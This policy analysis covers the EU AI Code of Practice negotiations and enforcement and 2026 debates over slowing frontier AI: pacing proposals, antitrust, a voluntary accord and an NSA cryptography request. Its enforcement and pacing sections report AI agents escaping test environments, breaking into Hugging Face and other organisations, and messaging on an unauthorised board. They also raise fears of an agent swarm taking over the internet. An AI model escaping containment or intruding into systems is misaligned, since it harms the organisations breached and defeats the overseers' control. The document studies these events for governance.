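The Code requires developers to check every model it covers for a set list of risks. The first draft, published by the European Commission, listed six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The second draft folded automated research into loss of control, which left five. It also moved other harms, such as privacy violations, to a separate list that companies only had to consider.

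Google and Microsoft then asked governments, in identical words, to move discrimination to the weaker list too. The campaign groups that obtained both papers point out that the third draft made this change. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) confirms that the final text requires particular attention to the four remaining risks.

Shared wording shows that the companies coordinated, but not that their request caused the change. The chairs also had a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can also discriminate, for example by rejecting job applicants because of their ethnicity. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) considers this reading too narrow, because one of the Act's recitals names bias and discrimination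 as examples of systemic risk. A joint letter from civil society groups, published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), added that the international scientific report on AI safety, which Bengio chaired, treats biased outputs as an established harm.

Besides the four fixed risks, the final text requires signatories to list other possible risks, including threats to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic. Discrimination could therefore be treated as a systemic risk again, but the company makes the first judgment.

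For three of the four risks that remained, the list mostly ratified what the companies were already doing. In April 2025 OpenAI's safety framework covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and Google DeepMind's covered similar ground. Neither included manipulation, which OpenAI had removed from its framework that month. Manipulation is the best candidate for a risk that the Code added, because Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

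### Reviews and training data

Companies also disliked reviewing their safety frameworks on a fixed schedule. The second draft called for a review every six months. The industry paper asked the chairs to remove this and require updates only after major changes in a model's risks. The chairs compromised in the final text, which requires a review every twelve months, or sooner if the company has reason to think its framework is no longer adequate.

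The companies got more of what they wanted on copyright, which BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called the "make or break" chapter. Under the first draft, signatories would have committed to checking the copyright status of datasets before buying them. Google and Microsoft said such rules would reverse the burden of proof. The third draft reduced this commitment to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about the data, and the final copyright chapter omitted the subject. Signatories still promised to respect machine-readable requests from websites not to copy their content, which some large developers said they already did.

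| Provision | Early draft | What companies wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Required for every model with systemic risk | Voluntary, or much narrower | Required, with two exceptions |
| Risks to check in every model | Six, including discrimination | Discrimination made optional | Four, without discrimination |
| Review of safety framework | Every six months | Only after major changes | Every twelve months, or sooner if needed |
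| Copyright in bought datasets | Check before buying | No such duty | Left out |

The duty to have a safety framework was the least controversial part. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and xAI, had promised to publish one. The Code went further, requiring signatories to give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework, and to estimate when they will build a model that reaches a higher level of risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* also welcomes the rule that companies publish summaries of their risk assessments, since several had published no framework.

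Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) compared eight companies' frameworks that November. OpenAI's framework provided for regular outside security audits. Meta's and xAI's did not mention audits, and the researchers found no public framework from three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. The Code's safety rules would therefore have required much smaller changes from companies like OpenAI than from the rest.

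### Each side accuses the drafters of rewriting the law

The companies' main complaint was that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The industry paper argued that the chairs had turned recitals into duties and extended rules for models to the products built on them. Outside evaluation best supports this view, because the Act's articles never mention it. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the American government's mission in Brussels had also written to the Commission to object to the Code.

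Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act made the opposite accusation. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they said the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text" that Parliament and governments had agreed on. They were mainly concerned about discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. The two complaints concern different parts of the text, and both have some basis. A short law leaves its details to whoever writes the code, and these writers needed wording that companies would sign.

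Paul Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Amin Oueslati, a policy researcher, thought this need for signatures was the real problem. Ten days before the final text appeared, they wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the Commission had given a few American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. Some in Brussels had come to judge the Code by how many big companies signed it, so a company could win changes by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February 2025 that it would not sign, before anyone knew what the final text would be.

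Nemitz and Oueslati argued that the Commission had more bargaining power than it was using, since it could give the Code general validity even if no company signed it. They also thought that companies often call a rule unworkable and then comply with it, as Google did when European law required it to remove search results about people on request.

The Commission had political reasons not to use its full bargaining power. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes how the Commission's priorities had moved since the Act passed, towards cutting red tape and catching up with competitors. The Trump administration was also threatening tariffs over European rules for technology companies. The Commission's recent promise to regulate less weakened its threat to legislate. Even so, outside evaluation stayed in the Code, which suggests that the companies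 did not expect to do better by letting the talks fail.

In a statement reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the chairs acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" but called the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* is more reserved, pointing out that the Code leaves some questions open, such as the criteria for reporting serious incidents.

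### Who signed

About 25 companies had signed the Code by the start of August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and France's Mistral. None of the big Chinese developers had signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected strongly to the rules on copyright. Meta refused the whole Code, saying it went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". The Commission and the board of member states judged the Code adequate on 1 August, so the Commission did not need to write rules of its own.

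The companies that signed the whole Code included those whose practices were already closest to it, much as Japanese firms that joined research consortia were already patenting more than others. Their signatures are therefore weak evidence that the Code changed anything. xAI's case is more informative, because it had published only a draft safety framework and had missed its own deadline to finish it. It released the final version in August 2025, a few weeks after signing. Meta refused to sign and had to explain its compliance separately, but it kept access to the European market.

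### After August 2026

For the first year, the companies had duties but the Commission could not punish them. The Commission also said it would treat signatories who had not yet put the whole code into practice as acting in good faith. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, test models itself, order changes, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

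The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with sales below €500 million. A company with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Even if it put the chance of such a fine at one in twenty, its expected loss would be €30 million, which would pay for a lot of outside testing. Companies could not be fined before August 2026, so until then they had only the prospect of this loss to consider.

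The first test came from incidents that the companies disclosed themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped an isolated environment for cybersecurity tests, reached the internet and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported three incidents of its own. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026), a testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured a simulation, which gave Anthropic's Claude real internet access. Claude broke into three organisations with fairly simple methods, such as guessing weak passwords.

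The Anthropic case shows a difficulty with outside testing. Evaluators learn the most from a version with few safeguards, but that version would also do the most damage if it leaked. The Code calls for evaluators to follow strict security rules, but each additional tester increases the risk of a security failure.

In October the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, their outside evaluations and how they monitor the use of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a panel of scientists including Bengio advised the office, so Bengio, who helped draft the Code, is now helping to enforce the Act. The replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January.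 A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

### Does the Act reach the laboratory?

Any such proceedings will depend on whether the Act covers what a company does before it releases a model. Some lawyers say it does not, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. An accidental escape from a simulation fits that definition poorly.

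The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from their "development" as well as their sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if this duty covered nothing before release. Signatories of the Code also agreed to manage risks throughout a model's life, including before it reaches the market. But the Code cannot extend the law, so this commitment helps the Commission only if the Act already covers the period before release.

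A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico took the middle position that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. This interpretation lets the Commission act on the July incident without claiming authority over every experiment. Its weakness is that the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the model had escaped. Sources told Bloomberg that the Commission might instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which would require the broader reading of Article 55.

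The exclusion protects a company only until it releases the model. The company would have a harder time invoking the exclusion if the model under test was already on sale or was a modified version of one already on sale. A court may have to decide how much a model has to change before it counts as new.

The most capable models may spend months inside a company, which uses them for its own research, before anyone outside can buy access. If the courts accept the lawyers' reading, the Commission could still fine a signatory for a dangerous release, but it would have to rely on the company to keep its word about everything before the release.

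## Bargaining over the pace of frontier AI in 2026

The European Union may lack authority over what happens inside a laboratory, but the American government should be better placed, because most of the leading laboratories are in the United States. In May 2026 a federal testing centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). That month the military also arranged for eight AI companies to run their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). When the pace of development became a public issue in September, several company leaders, unusually, asked for a slowdown and the president, also unusually, refused to impose one.

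### The companies ask for limits

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in an essay on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that companies had been using AI to build the next generation of AI since about the summer, and progress had sped up sharply. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

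He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Now he thought an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the same access as its own employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

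Sam Altman of OpenAI promised evaluators the same access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." He also repeated his suggestion that rivals review one another's models before release, according to Sharma's *From AI race to AI brakes* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but warned against letting a few entities control the technology, according to *Should frontier AI development slow down?* in The Indian Express. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger.

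The firm commitments concerned evaluators, who do not slow development by themselves. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that in most laboratories outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop a project.

OpenAI had already slowed down before any talks about pace. After its own accident in July, it paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little more than two weeks, and its largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in September. It had also restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

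Some critics doubted Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead has an interest in a rule that keeps everyone roughly where they are, but it also has the most to lose if rivals agree to slow down and then cheat. Its position alone therefore does not settle whether the call was sincere.

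### Rivals agreeing to do less

Amodei also asked for an antitrust waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on the pace of development (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to hold back their products is a classic example.

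Suppose two companies sell similar chatbots, and each could spend money to develop a better model. If only one does, it takes customers from the other. If both do, neither gains customers and both have spent the money. Both would therefore profit from an agreement to wait, while their subscribers would go without the better model. An agreement to wait for safety reasons would save the companies the same money, so a court would have trouble telling the two agreements apart.

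American courts have also been unsympathetic to the argument that competition itself is dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as a way to prevent unsafe work. The 1984 law that relaxed antitrust rules for joint research, and so helped SEMATECH, gives only partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Congress wrote it for firms that want to do research together, but a pacing agreement would have firms do less research.

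On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Companies may lawfully do the same thing if each decides for itself, so the plaintiffs will probably need more evidence than a few approving posts. The suit could still discourage private talks, because notes from any meeting might become evidence and plaintiffs who win such cases can recover three times their losses.

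Altman disagreed with Amodei, writing the day after the essay that companies did not need to wait for an exemption or legislation to start on safety. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests this as a model for AI safety, but adds that it does not necessarily cover agreements about pace, capabilities or release dates. The two men were partly talking about different things. Unlike Amodei's joint limits, Altman's shared tests and standards are close to what the agencies accepted in 2014.

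Officials have shown little interest in a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, said existing law was sufficient but offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. Most of the experts who answered the question in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from the agencies. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

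Amodei's later proposals count against that charge. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than federal ones, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). A company seeking legal protection would have little reason to ask for either. By November he was asking mainly for legislation, which would make a waiver less important because companies would be obeying a law rather than an agreement with their rivals.

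### Slowing down alone

Competition law matters because a laboratory that slows down alone may lose a great deal. In this simplified game, two laboratories can each slow down or race. Each cell gives laboratory 1's result first. The numbers are invented and combine profit and safety.

| | Laboratory 2 slows down | Laboratory 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory 1 slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Laboratory 1 races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

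Each laboratory does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. Firms choosing a common chip design had no reason to break a promise to switch, but a laboratory has a reason to break a promise to slow down. A law could make slowing down the better choice whatever the other does. With a fine of 2.5 for racing, a laboratory that races gets 1.5 if the other slows down and −0.5 if the other races, while one that slows down still gets 3 or 0.

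Laboratories that fear an accident enough might not need a fine to make them slow down. If racing while the other slowed down were worth only 2.5, each would slow down once it was more than 80% sure that the other would. Placing evaluators inside each company could provide that confidence, and Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any commitment.

Anthropic's handling of its own promises fits the first version better. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 the company dropped this unilateral commitment, reasoning that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

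Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down without having promised to. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced that the company would start training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). He said no security incident had prompted the delay. The company also planned to wait 14 days after training an advanced model before using it in research on its successors, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

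The law Amodei proposed in the same essay would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait. A company in the game above would act in much the same way, taking the steps it could manage alone and asking for a law to cover the rest. The pressure to keep moving is strong. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed agreements for up to $517 billion of computing over the eleven months to August 2026.

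### A voluntary accord

On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the leading companies and signed a one-page accord with six of them: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and an independent board committee to receive the reports. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), it contains no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. Trump called it "morally binding". According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), he had ruled out limits on development earlier that day, saying, "I will never stifle the growth" of the technology.

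None of the accord's four measures concerns pace. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised 17 days earlier to let evaluators work inside their companies, which is more intrusive than an annual audit, so the accord mostly confirmed their existing plans. It might change more at Meta and xAI, whose published safety frameworks did not mention outside security audits a year earlier. OpenAI also held back its Astra 6.1 model over safety concerns, but it announced this the day before the signing, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

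The companies' conduct will soon be easier to judge because they have accepted deadlines. On 3 December they agreed with officials to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by that January date.

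A voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, set up by an executive order of 2 June, is much harder to assess. The White House discussed it with the large companies in August but kept the text private, so outsiders cannot compare what the companies agreed to with what they had planned. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported complaints from smaller laboratories. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), campaigners asked Trump to publish the text.

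Culpepper's argument about salience would lead us to expect firms to lose ground by the autumn, because AI had become an election issue. They conceded something on data centres, which voters of both parties opposed in many communities. Trump said the executives had agreed to support local schools or reduce energy costs. But on the models themselves, public attention produced only the voluntary accord.

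### The request to pause cryptography research

In recent months, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind widely used internet encryption while testing unreleased models, and told the government about them. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) then asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies responded publicly in a joint statement on 5 December.

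We can apply the same three records here, comparing what the companies did before, what the agency asked for and what they announced.

| | Before | The government's request | Announced on 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Under way at both companies | Pause | No pause |
| Access | No announced limits on these findings | A small team, coordinating with the NSA | Restricted access to the findings, tighter security |
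| Publication | Anthropic published two new attacks in July | Consultation on what to disclose | Methods and exact dates withheld |
| The companies' own systems | New encryption several years away | Faster upgrades across the economy | New encryption in the first half of 2027 |

The request seems to have failed to slow research. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) quotes the companies as saying that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". This argument has some merit, since two companies found weaknesses independently within months of each other. But both used models more capable than any on sale, and an adversary without such models might need much longer. A pause could have been useful if it gave banks and hospitals more time to change their encryption.

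The companies' secrecy about their methods is the best candidate for an example of government steering. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had openly described an attack on a new digital signature scheme and another on a weakened version of a common cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but the later weaknesses concerned encryption that people rely on. Security researchers normally keep quiet about such flaws until someone can fix them, so the companies might well have withheld their methods without being asked. They said they had consulted officials closely on what to disclose and when, so officials probably had some influence on the details.

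The companies also promised safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic rush to tighten AI safeguards after finding cryptography flaws*. They had good commercial reasons for these safeguards and for upgrading their own systems. The state seems to have had some effect on how the companies handled the findings, but little or none on whether they kept looking for more.

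### More leverage for the state

The NSA could ask the companies to pause, but it apparently had no offer or threat that made agreeing worthwhile. Several proposals would give the state more to bargain with.

One is a licence. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed compulsory outside testing, with government power to block a release. His November essay extends the idea to training and internal use. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how such a system might grow. Companies would first notify the government of a large training run, later submit evidence that the run was acceptably safe, and eventually need approval, as they do for rocket launches. The rules would cover runs above a set amount of computing, because nobody knows exactly what a model can do before it is trained.

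Opponents say that licences would slow American companies while Chinese ones caught up, the same argument Trump makes for lighter rules. Ferguson's worry about moats also applies, since a large company can absorb the cost of approval more easily than a small one. Belfield answers that only a few companies can afford training runs on this scale anyway. Others think licences are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

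The Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) suggests a middle course modelled on drug regulation, in which companies develop models freely but can sell them only after the models pass tests. This would slow progress less, but it would not have prevented the July incident, because most of the agents were running a model that OpenAI had not released.

Chips would be a stronger lever. Belfield proposes that governments let only companies that accept oversight accumulate the advanced chips they need for frontier training. This is possible because many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one to three companies. Control of chips could then discourage staying outside the agreement, as control of radio frequencies did for GSM. Belfield acknowledges that the proposal would lose much of its force if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of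 chips less important. Companies also already own many chips. China has voiced concern that American calls for a slowdown are a coordinated effort to keep it from catching up. Amodei's plan gives this concern some basis, because he wants to block chip shipments to China and says the American lead would give companies time to be more careful.

The most ambitious proposal is a joint public-private project. Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies start with a pilot, expand it if it works and eventually merge the remaining frontier projects into it. He argues that this would be more legitimate and secure than leaving the work to large companies or individual states. It would also be extremely expensive. He estimates that by 2030 a single frontier training run could need tens of millions of chips and as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce, with total investment in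 the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Earlier joint programmes suggest another difficulty. ESPRIT's companies kept their core projects to themselves, and Japan's chip makers left product design out of their shared laboratory. AI companies would have the same reason to keep their best ideas out of the project. To prevent this, the state would have to stop them from training frontier models separately, probably by controlling chips, so the project depends on the previous proposal. A single project would also make mistakes harder to correct, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did, because no competitor would be trying a different approach. A government that had spent hundreds of billions on it might be even less willing to slow down.

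### Universities without the computers

Universities have little part in this bargaining. No academic body signed the September accord, and Belfield observes that no academic group could raise the money for frontier training. In earlier technology programmes, professors could offer the state knowledge the companies had not supplied. In frontier AI, the companies have the most capable models and decide who may study them. Cryptographers could check the attacks Anthropic published in July, for instance, but not the methods the companies now withhold.

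Many of the best-informed scientists work for the laboratories, where they can exert pressure mainly by speaking out or leaving. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic shortly before Amodei's essay and said the laboratories were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who tests alignment methods at Anthropic, stayed but put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%.

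Outside scientists can still advise. A United Nations scientific panel reviewed the July incident and concluded that stopping it did not ensure that people could control more capable systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. A laboratory could do this alone without slowing down, and university researchers could use the figures to see whether checking was falling behind. Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose an outside supervisor with authority to stop a project, which would need a contract or a law. They note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and became binding only later.
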